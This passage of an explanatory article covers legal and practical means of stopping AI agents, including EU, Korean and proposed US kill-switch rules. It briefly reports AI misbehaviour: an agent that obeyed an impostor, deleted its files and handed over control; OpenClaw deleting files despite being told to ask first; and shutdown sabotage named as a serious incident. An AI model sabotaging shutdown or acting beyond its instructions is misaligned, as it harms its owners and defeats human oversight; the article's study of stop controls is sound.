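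The stop-button rule was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it along with the Act's other high-risk requirements. These will apply to systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses from 2 December 2027, according to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives August 2028 as the date for AI built into regulated products.

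South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization lets the head of any central government agency request that a company carry out an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The company must comply unless it has good cause not to. But the science minister can only recommend that companies build the shutdown function, so an agency could request a shutdown from a company that has not built one. Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, lets the minister, after an investigation, order a company to end a violation, but it adds no power to stop a system in an emergency.

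The United States has no equivalent law. In July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act*, which was in a House subcommittee in early October. The bill would cover companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing. These companies would have to be able to stop the model from running, cut off particular users or all of them, and shut the system down.

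The Secretary of Homeland Security could order such measures after a serious incident. Serious incidents include unintended behavior that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage, sabotage of a shutdown instruction, and a loss of control. The company would have to preserve the model and its operating data, warn users, and confirm that it had complied, and the government would check. Ignoring an order could cost the company up to $20 million a day. The company could appeal, but the order would stay in force during the appeal.

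The bill is more specific than the European and Korean provisions about what happens during a stop, but the order would go to the company operating the AI technology. In the purchasing example, the order would not reach the manufacturer's queue, the scheduled job or the purchase orders at the supplier, and the loss would be far too small to justify issuing it. Companies that use agents will therefore have to arrange most stops themselves.

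### Who may stop an agent

The person who sees the harm may not have the access needed to stop it. Perez imagines an agent letting an oven overheat when the only person at home is a child without an account. For AI that controls physical equipment, Perez therefore recommends a marked manual control that anyone present can use without a password.

Software agents that accept commands over the internet need more protection. Perez describes a case in which a stranger changed their display name to match the owner's. The agent accepted the stranger as its owner, shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over administrative control. Something other than the agent should therefore check who is giving the order.

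Shutting down probably did less harm in that case than deleting the files and giving away control. A company could let any employee pause an agent but require proof of identity before anyone deletes its data, changes its owner or restarts it. Employees could then pause the agent quickly, and an impostor inside the company could do little with the pause beyond causing a delay.

Governments can also stop AI with powers meant for other purposes. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic could not separate users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Lieu argues that the government had "no graduated options" and should not have to invent a procedure in an emergency. The bill would also require the Secretary to consider milder measures, such as slowing a system down, disabling one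 capability or moving users to an earlier version.

### False stops and restarts

When a system is easy to stop, people are more likely to stop it needlessly. Washington's transit authority once kept its escalator stop buttons inconspicuous because it feared pranksters, and put up prominent signs only after a rider died. A needless pause of the purchasing agent might delay some parts by an afternoon, so the company can reasonably stop it on weak evidence.

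Stopping a trading agent can be riskier. Suppose it has bought $1 million of shares and is about to sell $1 million of futures contracts to offset any fall in the shares' price. Stopping it between the two trades would leave the firm exposed to that fall. The stop procedure should then hand the unfinished trade to a person or to a simple program that can only reduce the firm's risk. Perez similarly argues that hospitals, banks and utilities should be able to provide a minimum service without AI while someone investigates.

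Restarting can also bring the original problem back. If the purchasing agent's program saved its queue, a restart could send the six waiting orders. As with a machine's emergency stop, releasing the stop should permit a restart without causing one. Before restarting, staff need to clear the queue, find out why the agent bought the wrong part, fix the cause and issue new credentials. They can start with a low spending cap and raise it after the agent has worked correctly for a while.

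An agent's assurances are not a sufficient safeguard. OpenClaw apologized to Yue for the deletions and promised not to repeat them, but it had made them despite Yue's instruction to ask first.

None of the forty instruments Perez surveyed specifies who may approve a restart or what evidence they need. In the June case, Anthropic trained a filter to block the safeguard bypass the government had pointed to. It then restored access in stages, and its public model was available worldwide again on 1 July.
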